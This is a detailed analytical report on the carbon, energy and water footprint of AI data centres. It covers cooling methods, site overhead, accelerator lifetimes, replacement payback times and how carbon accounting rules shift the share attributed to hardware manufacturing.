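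Estimates would remain uncertain even if every company used the same boundary. For nodes from 28 nm to 7 nm, *CarbonClarity* found that the 95th percentile of embodied carbon per square centimetre was up to 1.6 times the average, partly because fabs vary so much in the energy they use per unit area. If that spread also holds at 5 nm, the actual value for the H100's memory and chips could be about 175 kg when the average estimate is 110 kg. Suppliers would have to publish the electricity they use per wafer, their yields and the share of fluorinated gas they destroy to narrow this range.

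## How much cooling, buildings and power equipment add

Estimates for a single accelerator or server exclude the pumps, chillers, transformers, batteries and building around it. These all take energy to make, and some also use electricity. PUE includes the electricity used by cooling pumps, fans and chillers, but not the cooling plant's embodied emissions, the refrigerant it leaks or any water it evaporates.

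### How heat leaves an AI rack

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans in each server pull cold air from one aisle and blow hot air into the next, and air handlers cool it and send it round again. *Pursuing a hierarchical taxonomy in a water-cooled data center room* describes air as the most common coolant because it is easy to install and run. But air carries little heat:

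heat removed per second = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

A cubic metre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a cubic metre of air. The 72 accelerators in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks can give off 86 kilowatts of heat. If the coolant warms by 10°C, removing that heat takes about 7 cubic metres of air or 2 litres of water per second. Air systems generally can't keep temperatures stable above about 50 kilowatts per rack, according to *Toxicological and environmental evaluation of the two-phase immersion cooling fluid HFO-153-10mczz-E*. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google has cooled its training TPUs only with liquid since 2018.

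Liquid cooling usually uses a cold plate, a flat metal container that sits on the chip while pumps push coolant through it in a closed loop. Immersion cooling puts the whole server in a tank of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. In one-phase immersion, pumps circulate the fluid. In two-phase immersion, the fluid boils off the hot chips, and the vapour condenses and drips back into the tank.

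These methods only move heat out of the server, and the site still has to release it outdoors. That is easier when the cooling water is warm. At Jean Zay, the French supercomputer, water enters the H100 racks at 30°C and leaves at 36°C. The outside air is cooler than that for most of the year, so the chillers have less heat to remove.

### From chip power to site power

PUE applies to everything the computers draw, so estimating a site's power from a chip's takes two multiplications:

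site power = chip power × server factor × PUE

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the electricity used to develop the Olmo 3 language models, mostly on a cluster of H100s in Texas. They multiply GPU power by Epoch AI's server factor of 1.74 and by a PUE of 1.2, so a GPU drawing 600 watts needs about 1,250 watts at the site, of which about 210 go to cooling and power losses.

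Overhead accounts for 1 − 1/PUE of a site's electricity, or 17% at a PUE of 1.2. *Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (Jadhav, Nagaraju and Liu, 2026) cites a much higher range of 33% to 40% for cooling alone in typical facilities, which would require a PUE of at least 1.5. That range may fit older or smaller sites, but it is far too high for the large operators that run most AI hardware.

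PUE can also hide savings from liquid cooling, because it counts server fans as computing. Suppose an air-cooled site uses 100 kWh in its servers, 10 of them for fans, and 20 kWh for everything else, which gives a PUE of 1.20. If cold plates save 8 kWh of fan energy and 1 kWh of other cooling, the site's electricity use falls from 120 to 111 kWh, but its PUE rises to 1.21.

### Trading water for electricity

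Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.68 kWh of heat and takes very little electricity. A site that removed all its heat this way would need about 1.5 litres per kWh. A site that doesn't evaporate water has to use bigger fans or run compressors, which raises its PUE. Operators report water use as water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres they use on site for each kWh that reaches the computers.

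| Site or fleet | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 cluster, Texas | 1.20 | 0 |
| Jean Zay, France, 2025 | 1.21 (H100 partition) | 0.07 (whole centre) |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| Amazon, 2025 | – | 0.12 |
| Google | 1.10 (2024) | 1.15 (2025) |

The figures for the two individual sites cover only AI machines, while the company figures cover all kinds of computing. The Amazon and Google water figures come from TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, which also gives an industry average of 0.84. Jean Zay's 0.07 was calculated by dividing by the centre's total electricity. The usual definition divides by only the electricity that reaches the computers, which gives 0.09.

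Google has the lowest PUE in the table and by far the highest WUE. For each kWh of computing, it uses 0.07 kWh less overhead than Microsoft but 0.88 litres more water, or about 13 litres for each kWh saved. The rate appears similar in Microsoft's undated figures for individual locations. Its Arizona sites have a PUE of 1.18 and a WUE of 1.63, while Singapore has 1.34 and 0.01, so Arizona uses about 10 litres more water for each kWh of overhead saved. Climate affects both comparisons. Microsoft's Wyoming sites have a PUE of 1.11 and a WUE of only 0.13 because cold air cools them for most of the year.

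Dry cooling in Singapore would save far more water on site than power stations would evaporate to supply its extra electricity. The extra 0.16 kWh of overhead per kWh of computing would save 1.6 litres on site and evaporate about 0.2 litres at the power station, at the rate of 1.29 litres per kWh that Morrison and colleagues use for their Texas electricity. But the extra electricity would also add 55 grams of CO2e per kWh of computing on a grid at 345 grams per kWh, Google's location-based average for 2024.

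A data centre with a WUE of zero can still use water through its electricity supply. The Texas cluster evaporates none on site, yet Morrison and colleagues attribute 15,887 cubic metres to developing Olmo 3, almost all of it at power plants. Jean Zay evaporates about 1,500 cubic metres a year on site, and its power supply accounts for almost 19,000, based on the 0.86 litres per kWh that the assessment quotes for French electricity.

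The impact of water use also depends on where the water comes from. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) puts 48% of the company's water consumption in areas of water stress. The company needs water for cooling about 10% of the year in Virginia and up to 40% in Phoenix, and in 2024 it introduced a closed-loop design for AI that evaporates no water (Microsoft, 2026). Google's water consumption rose 34% in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres), according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its electricity demand rose 37%, so water use per kWh hardly changed.

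### Microsoft's comparison of cooling methods

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Microsoft researchers compared air cooling, cold plates and both kinds of immersion cooling over a data centre's whole life. They counted raw materials, the manufacture of chips, servers and cooling equipment, transport, operation and disposal. Their water figures include water used by power stations and component factories. Some suppliers would not share data, so the researchers filled the gaps with formulas.

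Microsoft says cold plates cut lifetime emissions and energy demand by roughly 15% compared with air cooling, and water use by 30% to 50%. The three liquid cooling methods studied cut emissions by 15% to 21%, energy demand by 15% to 20% and water use by 31% to 52%. Cold plates did about as well as immersion, and Microsoft is installing them and does not use immersion in its data centres. Two-phase immersion depends on PFAS fluids, persistent chemicals that regulators in the European Union and the United States are scrutinising.

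The energy saving is larger than an efficient operator could achieve by lowering PUE alone. Microsoft's average PUE is now 1.17, so removing all overhead would save only 14.5%. The air-cooled baseline must therefore have a higher PUE, or much of the saving must come from inside the servers, where the fans are.

Switching to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85% to 90% regardless of the cooling method, so the power supply affects emissions far more than the coolant does. The remaining 10% to 15% is close to the 9% embodied share that Google reports for a TPU v5p under location-based accounting.

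The study covers ordinary server processors. Microsoft expects similar improvements for AI chips and is working on a follow-up, but the comparison would have to change because air can't cool an 86-kilowatt rack. The alternative to liquid cooling is to spread the same accelerators over more racks, which takes more floor space and longer cables.

### A whole site: Jean Zay

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* is one of the few public inventories that list cooling and power equipment separately. It covers the part of Jean Zay with 1,456 H100s, where the French consortium trained the model. The table reports emissions and uses a corrected figure for refrigerant leaks.

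| Item | To make (t CO2e) | Lifetime (years) | Per year (t CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and GPUs | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Power chain | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Refrigerant leaks | – | – | 20.0 |
| Backup diesel | – | – | 2.8 |
| Electricity | – | – | 223.5 |
| Total | 2,169 | | 422.5 |

The site loses 14 kg of the refrigerant R134a a year. At 1,430 kg CO2e per kilogram, that is 20 tonnes of CO2e, but the assessment gives 15. The misprint could be the 14 kg rather than the 15 tonnes, since 15 tonnes would correspond to about 10.5 kg. A comparison with Microsoft supports the 20 tonnes. Spread over the partition's 10,299 MWh a year, 20 tonnes is 1.9 grams per kWh, the same as Microsoft's company-wide refrigerant emissions of 70,131 tonnes divided by its electricity use. Microsoft's figure includes offices, so a match this close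 is partly luck.

The correction raises the yearly total for everything except electricity from 194 to 199 tonnes. Counting the leaks and diesel as operation makes a bigger difference. The assessment groups them with manufacturing, which produces its nearly equal split, but both sources emit while the machine runs. Moving them to operation leaves embodied emissions at 42% of the total and operation at 58%.

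Making the cooling system and power chain emitted 880 tonnes, or about 600 kg per GPU, nearly four times the 164 kg that Nvidia reports for the GPU itself. The cooling and power equipment lasts much longer, so the yearly figures are closer, at 28 kg and 16 kg.

On the French grid, cooling equipment and refrigerant leaks emit more than the electricity used for cooling. The Jean Zay partition's cooling and power losses use 1,787 MWh a year, which emits 39 tonnes of CO2e, while the equipment and leaks add 61 tonnes. On a grid at 345 grams per kWh, the same electricity would emit about 620 tonnes, ten times as much as the equipment and leaks. The operator plans to replace the refrigerant R134a, which could save up to 20 tonnes a year, about half as much as eliminating all the cooling and power losses.

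The assessment describes the 1,787 MWh as a proportional share of the centre's overhead, but it isn't proportional to electricity use. The partition uses 53% of the electricity that reaches Jean Zay's computers and storage and is assigned only 31% of the overhead. The whole centre's PUE works out at 1.36, compared with the 1.21 reported for the partition. Liquid cooling may well justify the smaller share. If it doesn't, allocating overhead by electricity use raises the partition's electricity emissions from 224 to about 251 tonnes.

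The centre also sends about 6,500 MWh of waste heat a year to a district heating network, enough for around 1,500 new homes. The assessment leaves this out of the carbon total, as its method requires. It also leaves out the building, which is more than 50 years old.

The 612 tonnes for cooling is the least reliable figure in the inventory. It dates from 2020, four years before the H100 partition arrived, and comes to about 520 tonnes per megawatt of site power. Jadhav and colleagues listed the materials in the cooling plant of Frontier, the Tennessee supercomputer, and calculated a total of at least 1,357 tonnes. Frontier draws about 23 megawatts, so that is about 60 tonnes per megawatt. They counted pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and cooling towers, but not the units that distribute coolant inside the hall. That omission and Frontier's size explain some of the nearly ninefold gap, but probably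 not all of it.

At Frontier, embodied emissions are about 41% of the cooling plant's total over seven years, and would be a smaller share over a longer life. The rest comes from running pumps and fans on a grid that Jadhav and colleagues expect to get cleaner. They also found that two cooling loops instead of four would have saved 50 tonnes of emissions, mostly in pipework, but they expect that design to cause 22 hours of downtime a year instead of 0.4. Frontier's electricity emits 50 tonnes in about seven hours, at the 0.308 kg per kWh they use for the local grid in 2024.

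*Carbon Footprint of AI Data Centers* (d'Orgeval, Assoumou and colleagues, 2024) assessed a design for a 3.6-megawatt H100 site in France over 20 years, including the building. It attributed 70% of emissions to manufacturing and 29% to use, compared with an embodied share of 42% in the Jean Zay inventory. The study assumes that servers are replaced every five years. Using five years for Jean Zay's servers and storage would raise its embodied share to 55%, accounting for about half of the difference. The design comes from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, where some of the researchers work, and the count omits pumps and some cables for lack of data.

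### The building in Google's study

The building figure from Schneider and colleagues also covers the site's cooling and power systems. For a TPU v5p, that figure is 218 kg, which is a fifth of the chip's embodied emissions but only 2% of its lifetime emissions under location-based accounting and 4% under market-based accounting.

Google divides construction emissions among machines by electricity use. The building share is about 6.9 grams per kWh for all five TPUs. Jean Zay's cooling system and power equipment add 4.0 grams per kWh, excluding the building, so the two estimates are compatible. Allocating by electricity use makes sense when power determines the size of a site, as it usually does for AI, but it also means a chip's share of building emissions falls automatically when the chip becomes more efficient.

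Amortisation makes the building look small because the 218 kg covers only six years of a 20-year life. The full amount per v5p is about 730 kg, not far below the 884 kg for making and shipping the chip and its share of the host. A company that constructs a new building for each batch of chips releases both amounts before the machines start work. Google's accounts show a smaller share for buildings, partly because they include many other machines. Its data centre construction emitted about 2.3 million tonnes in 2025, according to The Heart of Tech's newsletter article *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, or about a quarter of the 8.98 million tonnes Alphabet reported for capital goods.

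### Generators, batteries and gas turbines

Most sites keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them regularly to test them. The fuel adds little to emissions. The 900 litres Jean Zay uses each year cause less than 1% of its emissions, and Microsoft's direct emissions from all fuel and refrigerant equal 1.4% of its location-based electricity emissions. Microsoft's diesel use rose by 51% in its 2025 fiscal year, though, twice as fast as its electricity use. The Jean Zay assessment describes its power chain as backup power supplies and distribution, so it may not include making the generators.

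Batteries add much embodied carbon only when they are large. *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026), a data centre simulator, gives a range of 30 to 500 kg CO2e for making each kWh of battery capacity and uses 100 kg in its experiments, with a ten-year life. At 100 kg, a battery that carries one megawatt for five minutes, long enough for generators to start, adds less than a tonne a year. One that carries the same load for four hours adds 40 tonnes a year. Drawing a megawatt for a year emits about 3,000 tonnes at 345 grams per kWh, so even the four-hour battery adds just over 1%. On the French grid, the same electricity emits only 190 tonnes, and that battery adds a fifth.

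Gas turbines would raise the total far more because of the fuel they burn. Some companies, including xAI, have installed them on site because they couldn't wait for a grid connection. Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 kg of CO2 per kWh of heat, so a simple turbine that converts 35% of the heat into electricity emits about 0.57 kg per kWh, not counting methane leaks from wells and pipelines. Generating a v5p's electricity this way would emit about 18 tonnes over six years instead of 11.5, and the embodied share would fall from 9% to 6%. Because the company burns the fuel itself, these are direct emissions, which clean-power purchases don't reduce under the usual accounting rules. Schneider and colleagues include diesel for backup and gas for heating, but they calculate emissions from the machines' electricity using Google's average grid factors, so their results don't apply to a site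 that generates its own power from gas.

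## How long hardware lasts and when replacing it saves energy

Cooling systems and power equipment stay in service for twenty years or more. Chips have much shorter lives, and analysts disagree about how short. Schneider and colleagues assume six years for Google's TPU machines. Morrison and colleagues assume four for their H100s, a figure they took from earlier papers. Vanderbauwhede, in *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, assumes three and calls this conservative because GPU servers are "replaced within 1.5 to 2 years", but he cites no source for that claim. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* assumes ten years at Jean Zay.

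Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a working life. Jean Zay's operators run GPUs hard for five or six years, keeping them busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then move them to lighter jobs for several more. The hard-use period is close to Google's six years. The H100s only arrived in 2024, so their ten-year life is still only planned, and the inventory spreads their manufacturing emissions evenly over it. If the GPUs do half as much work in each of the last four years, their total work equals eight years of hard use. Each of the first six years should then be assigned about 94 of the 748 tonnes CO2e instead of 75.

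The assumed hardware lifetime matters little in some studies. Morrison and colleagues attribute 172 of their total 4,251 tonnes of CO2e to making hardware, so assuming a lifetime of two years instead of four would raise that total by 4%. The assumption matters more for Vanderbauwhede, who projects the world's AI data centre emissions and finds that embodied emissions could rival operational ones in the worst case.

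### What company accounts show

Companies spread the purchase price of their servers over a stated useful life. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies have lengthened this from three or four years to five or six. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and from five to six in January 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In early 2025 it cut the life of some equipment back to five years, citing the pace of AI development. Meta raised the life of most of its servers to five and a half years in the same reporting season. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft later extended the lives of its data centres, which needn't mean longer lives for the chips inside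 them.

The investor Michael Burry argues that these lives are too long and that companies replace the hardware every two to three years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replies that its customers consistently assume lives of four to six years, based on how long the chips stay in use. Both sides have money at stake. Amazon adopted a longer life in 2024, which cut its reported costs by $3.2 billion that year, and Nvidia benefits if buyers expect its chips to last.

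Cooper points out that an asset's useful life in a company's accounts is the period for which that company expects to use it, so two companies can correctly report different lives for the same machine. If a cloud company sells its GPUs after three years and the buyer runs them for three more, three years is the right figure for each company's accounts, but the hardware lasted six. An analyst who assigns all the embodied emissions to the cloud company's three years and again to the buyer's counts them twice.

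Some critics use a stricter test, under which an asset is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating expenses and cost of capital (Fortune, 2026). A GPU can fail this test years before anyone switches it off, because an owner who has already paid for it will keep running it as long as the revenue covers the running costs. Rajgopal (2026) makes a related point in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, that a working chip doesn't prove the accounting was right or the investment paid off. For embodied energy, the relevant life is the time until the chip stops doing useful work.

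In late 2024 Amazon took about $920 million in charges, mostly for servers and network equipment it had decided to retire early. Its accounts don't separate AI hardware from ordinary servers, so they don't show how long accelerators last.

### How often accelerators fail

A common estimate is that 9% of GPUs fail each year. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces this figure to Meta's training of the Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. Scaling those 220 events to a full year gives about nine per hundred GPUs. But these events were interruptions to the training job, and a restart clears most memory errors without replacing the GPU.

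Better evidence comes from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed two and a half years of its error logs. They counted more than 63,000 errors on its 848 A40 and A100 cards. About 61% were a type of memory error that came almost entirely from one GPU. Only six cards had uncorrectable double-bit memory errors, and the researchers think staff probably replaced those.

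Zeoli counts six cards physically replaced among Delta's A100s and H100s, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on about two cards over five months, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than most AI hardware, with average utilisation of about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a longer record, from 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100s that ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Zeoli reports that 0.4% of them ever reported a double-bit memory error. That figure leaves out other kinds of fault, and some ageing GPUs start to produce wrong answers without reporting any error.

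Even if 9% of GPUs failed permanently each year, a fleet that its owner planned to keep for six years would still average about 4.6 years of service. The average would fall to three years only if about a quarter of the working GPUs failed every year.

Failures add to embodied energy mainly through spare hardware. Delta's GPU nodes were available 99.5% of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. Cui and colleagues simulated larger systems with the same availability and found that operators would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than the work requires. Embodied energy per useful FLOP rises by the same percentage. Raising availability to 99.9% would cut the number of spares to about a quarter of that.

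### What happens to old chips

Cloud companies have kept older GPU models for more than six years. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the launch date he gives for the chip. Azure retired the V100 at eight years, and both companies retired the K80 at about seven. These ages count from each model's launch, so cards bought later were younger when they were retired. The end of software support can also prompt retirement. Nvidia, for example, dropped the V100's generation from its programming platform, CUDA, in August 2025.

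Rental prices show that old chips still have customers. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and six years later the price was $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli puts the running cost at about $0.40 an hour, most of it for space in a data centre and only $0.05 for power. If the rent keeps falling by 18% a year, as it has on average, it will take nearly six more years to reach the running cost. The cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029.

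That forecast could easily be wrong, because prices depend on how scarce computing is. The price of a one-year contract for an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. In a glut, owners would probably switch off the oldest chips first.

Most AI chips are too new to show when companies will retire them. If a fleet grows by 50% a year and every chip lasts six years, 61% of the chips are no more than two years old, so a scarcity of old chips doesn't show that companies retire them early. The available evidence fits a working life of about six years, perhaps followed by a few years of lighter use, much better than a working life of two years. A chip may spend only its first three years on the most demanding work.

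### What a shorter life does to the TPU v5p

How long a v5p runs noticeably changes the embodied share of its emissions, but changes its total emissions much less. Making and shipping the chip and its share of the host emits 884 kg CO2e however long the chip runs. A shorter life reduces the electricity emissions in proportion, and also the chip's share of the building's emissions, because the next machine takes over the space.

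| Useful life | Embodied (kg CO2e) | Embodied share, market-based | Embodied share, location-based | Total, location-based (g CO2e per exaFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 993 | 32% | 15% | 709 |
| 6 years | 1,101 | 20% | 9% | 663 |
| 10 years | 1,247 | 15% | 6% | 644 |

Shortening the hardware's life from six years to three raises total emissions per exaFLOP by 7% under location-based accounting and 16% under market-based accounting. Extending it to ten years cuts them by only about 3% and 6.5%, respectively. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) similarly finds that extending the life of Nvidia's older T4 GPU from four years to eight lowers the embodied share of its emissions, most of all on clean grids.

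The table assumes that a chip does the same work with the same electricity every year. But Google's v5p chips used 25% more electricity per exaFLOP in January 2026 than when the company first measured them. On an average grid, that increase far outweighs the 3% saved by a longer life.

Manufacturing accounts for a smaller share of energy than of emissions. A v5p uses about 31,500 kWh over six years, and 2,000 kWh is a high estimate of the energy used in making it and its share of the host. On those figures, manufacturing accounts for 6% of the total energy if the chip is used for six years and 11% if it is used for three.

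### When a more efficient chip repays its manufacture

An owner may replace a working chip because a newer one does the same job with less electricity. The emissions from making the new chip come first, and the savings follow:

payback time = embodied emissions of the new chip ÷ (electricity saved per year × grid emission factor)

In Google's fleet of general-purpose TPUs, the v5e used 2.16 kWh per exaFLOP and the v6e used 0.86, a saving of 1.30 kWh. The v6e's embodied emissions are 692 kg, or 38 grams per exaFLOP over the roughly 18,200 exaFLOPs it performs in six years. One v6e does the work of about 4.7 v5es and uses roughly 3,950 kWh less a year than they would.

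| Electricity | Grid factor (g CO2e per kWh) | Saved per exaFLOP (g CO2e) | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's location-based average, 2023 | 366 | 476 | 6 months |
| Google's cleanest regions, 2023 | 31 | 40 | 5.7 years |
| France, 2024 | 21.7 | 28 | 8 years |

In Google's cleanest regions, where local carbon-free power matches more than 90% of its electricity hour by hour, a v6e that replaces a v5e takes nearly its whole six-year life to save as much carbon as was emitted in making it. In France it never does. Replacement saves carbon over the v6e's life only where the grid emits more than about 29 grams of CO2e per kWh. The savings also have to offset the manufacturing emissions before the old chip would have retired anyway, so on a clean grid it is better to keep a v5e that has three years of work left.

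Google's 692 kg includes 109 kg for the data centre building. If the v6e goes into an existing building, only the other 583 kg counts, and the time needed to offset it shortens to about five months on the average grid and just under five years in the cleanest regions.

If the aim is to save energy, the carbon intensity of the site's grid doesn't matter. Making the v6e and its share of the host took an estimated 1,300 kWh, based on 583 kg of emissions at 0.45 kg per kWh, the rough average for East Asian grids. The replacement saves that much electricity in about four months, whether the site is in France or Texas.

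These results depend on how well a FLOP measures useful work. Schneider and colleagues also ran the same two training jobs on both chips. The v6e used 36% less electricity per training step on one job and 26% less on the other, compared with 60% less per exaFLOP across the fleet. For the second job, their figures imply that the v6e recorded about 29% more FLOPs for the same step. Based on the savings from these jobs and excluding the building, the payback time is 13 to 21 months on the average grid and more than a decade in the cleanest regions.

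When machines are lightly used, a replacement also takes longer to save the energy spent making it. In *CarbonSim*, Hans, Zhao and Lee (2026) measured processors from 2009 to 2022 and modelled their emissions in places from Quebec to Queensland. Replacing old machines cut emissions where the grid was dirty and the machines were busy. At low utilisation, a 2020 machine used less energy than a 2022 one. They tested ordinary desktop and laptop processors, which have improved more slowly than AI accelerators, so their case for keeping old hardware is weaker for TPUs.

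Owners could also replace only the part that has improved. *EcoServe* (2025) models an AI server whose host takes 800 kg CO2e to make and whose GPU takes 120 kg, with GPU energy efficiency doubling every 3.5 years. Replacing the GPU every three years and the host every nine saves about 16% of emissions over ten years, compared with replacing both every four years. Most of the saving comes from making fewer hosts. This works only if the old host suits the new accelerator, and Google tripled host memory between its v5e and v6e TPUs.

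### When a site is short of power

A company that can't get more electricity may replace working chips to get more computation from the same supply. One megawatt of site power runs about 6,200 v5es or 3,350 v6es, and the v6es together do 2.5 times as much work. The site's electricity use doesn't fall, and making the new machines emits about 1,950 tonnes CO2e, about as much as seven months of the site's electricity use at 366 grams per kWh.

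Whether this saves energy depends on the alternative. If the company would otherwise have run the extra work on v5es elsewhere, replacement avoids using another 1.5 megawatts. If it could have kept its v5es and opened a second site with v6es, the extra work would have needed 0.6 megawatts and 40% fewer new chips than replacement. If someone else buys the old v5es and keeps them running, the world's electricity use goes up.

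Replacing GPUs isn't always profitable, even when power is scarce. At Zeoli's 2026 prices, an A100 earns between $2.55 and $3.95 an hour for each kilowatt of its rated power, and an H100 earns about $3.90. Swapping A100s for H100s would therefore raise a site's revenue by somewhere between nothing and about half, and would cost about $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server and network. Replacement is more likely to be profitable with newer chips that do more work per watt.

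### Why the old chip's emissions drop out

None of these payback calculations includes the emissions from making the v5e, because those gases are already in the atmosphere whether the chip is kept or scrapped. Economists call this a sunk cost.

*The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024) found that a widely used measure, Software Carbon Intensity, can lead data centres to run jobs on servers that cause more emissions. The measure adds a job's electricity emissions to a share of the server's embodied emissions. Suppose a job causes 20 grams of electricity emissions on a new server, with an embodied share of 30 grams, and 30 grams on an old one, with an embodied share of 10 grams. The measure gives 50 grams for the new server and 40 for the old, so a scheduler picks the old one. The embodied emissions have already occurred, so this choice emits 10 grams more than necessary.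 The problem matters most in partly busy data centres, because a scheduler has no choice of server in a full one.

Hans and colleagues also count a share of the old machines' embodied emissions when they compare machines. That share should be zero in a decision about whether to keep a machine, so correcting it would strengthen their case for keeping old hardware.

Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting*, accept the argument about sunk carbon but note that a measure based only on electricity gives customers no credit for reserving or buying less hardware. The emissions from making a chip are avoidable until it is made, so they belong in the decision to buy it.

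A forecast also has to include every chip that companies will make to replace retired ones. The table gives the new chips needed each year as a share of all chips in service.

| Useful life | Fleet of constant size | Fleet growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 60% |
| 3 years | 33% | 47% |
| 6 years | 17% | 37% |
| 10 years | 10% | 34% |

In a fleet of constant size, cutting the chips' useful life from six years to three doubles the number that factories have to make. In a fleet growing by 50% a year, the same cut raises that number by only about 30%, because most of the new chips add capacity instead of replacing old ones.

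## Why the manufacturing share changes with the accounting rule

Morrison and colleagues attribute 4% of the emissions from developing the Olmo 3 language models to making hardware. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* puts the manufacturing share at 46% for a French model. Alphabet's inventory for 2025 implies an even higher share, with capital goods causing about three quarters of the combined market-based emissions from capital goods and purchased energy. These figures can all be right because the analysts chose different emissions factors for electricity and counted manufacturing emissions in different years.

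The shares in this section are shares of emissions, because accounting rules don't change energy use.

### The emissions assigned to each kWh

The embodied share of a machine's lifetime emissions is:

embodied share = *M* ÷ (*M* + *E* × *F*)

where *M* is the embodied emissions in kg, *E* is the electricity used over the machine's life in kWh, and *F* is the emissions factor in kg per kWh. For a v5p, *M* is 1,101 kg and *E* is about 31,500 kWh. Patterson's essay for SIGARCH gives factors of about 840 grams per kWh for West Virginia, which burns mostly coal, 80 for Seattle, which has hydropower, and 10 for Oslo. The same chip's embodied share would be 4% in West Virginia, 30% in Seattle and 78% in Oslo. These are location-based shares, and they differ because the local power stations differ.

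Under market-based accounting, a company also subtracts the clean power it buys. Generators receive one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity they produce, and a company that buys the certificate can count that MWh as its own. Current rules treat the United States and Canada as one market and accept certificates from any hour of the year. A company could run v5ps in West Virginia, buy enough certificates from wind farms in Texas, and report no emissions from electricity. The chips' embodied share would then be 100% under market-based accounting and 4% under location-based accounting.

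Google has proposed a stricter version of the market-based method, called 24/7 carbon-free energy. A company gets credit for clean power only if a plant on the same local grid (the continental United States has 66) generated it in the hour the company used it. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh every hour, and its owner buys the output of a nearby solar farm that generates 200 MWh an hour for 12 hours a day and nothing at night. The farm generates 2,400 MWh a day, as much as the data centre uses, so the owner reports zero emissions under annual matching. Under hourly matching, only half of the solar output counts, and the owner reports the grid's emissions for the 1,200 MWh used at night.

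Schneider and colleagues calculated Google's 2023 emissions factor under all three methods. They also calculated a separate factor for the regions where clean power already matched more than 90% of Google's electricity use hour by hour. The table applies these factors to two TPUs.

| Method | Factor (g CO2e per kWh) | Electricity emissions, v6e (kg CO2e) | Embodied share, v6e | Embodied share, v5p |
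|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 5,759 | 11% | 9% |
| Hourly matching | 212 | 3,305 | 17% | 14% |
| Market-based | 135 | 2,141 | 24% | 20% |
| Hourly matching, 90% clean power | 31 | 509 | 58% | 53% |

In the last row, operation falls to about 40% of the v6e's emissions. Schneider and colleagues present this as a hypothetical future for Google's whole fleet. Google is not getting closer to it, as its hourly match went from about 66% in 2024 to about 65% in 2025 (Cruz, 2026, *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*).

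The researchers also considered what would happen if TPU factories ran on 90% clean power. They assumed that electricity causes half of manufacturing emissions, as TSMC reports for its own total, and found that manufacturing emissions would fall by 47%. They describe the resulting split between embodied and operational emissions as around 50% each. But their totals imply that embodied emissions would be closer to 41% of the total, because the factories would get cleaner while the data centres stayed the same.

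The market-based share has a further bias. Schneider and colleagues model each component's factory using its country's electricity mix, so Google gets credit for its clean power purchases but its suppliers mostly don't. The location-based share applies the same rule to Google and its suppliers, which makes it a better guide to the emissions of the hardware itself. The market-based share instead reflects how much of Google's reported footprint remains after its purchases.

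The effect of those purchases varies by company. Patterson lists 2023 location-based and market-based emissions for several large technology companies. The last column of the next table shows a v5p's estimated embodied share if its electricity had Google's location-based emission factor and its owner's purchases reduced the emissions by the same proportion as each company's did.

| Company | Location-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Market-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Embodied share of a v5p |
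|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9.3 | 3.4 | 21% |
| Amazon | 15.7 | 2.8 | 35% |
| Microsoft | 8.1 | 0.4 | 66% |

The chip, the electricity and the grid are the same in every row. Manufacturing appears to dominate in Microsoft's row mostly because the company bought a lot of certificates that year. Microsoft has since paused its purchases of certificates sold separately from the power itself. According to Cruz, it cites the pause, along with new data centres, as a reason its reported emissions rose 25% in its latest financial year. The pause raises the operational share of its machines' reported emissions without changing the machines or, in the short run, the power stations.

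Location-based factors also vary. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimated the electricity sources of 403 large American data centres between May 2024 and April 2025, and found that their carbon intensity was about 560 grams per kWh, 52% above the national average of 369 grams. At that factor, a v5p's embodied share would be 6%. Analysts who use the national average for an American site may overstate manufacturing's share, even if they credit no clean power.

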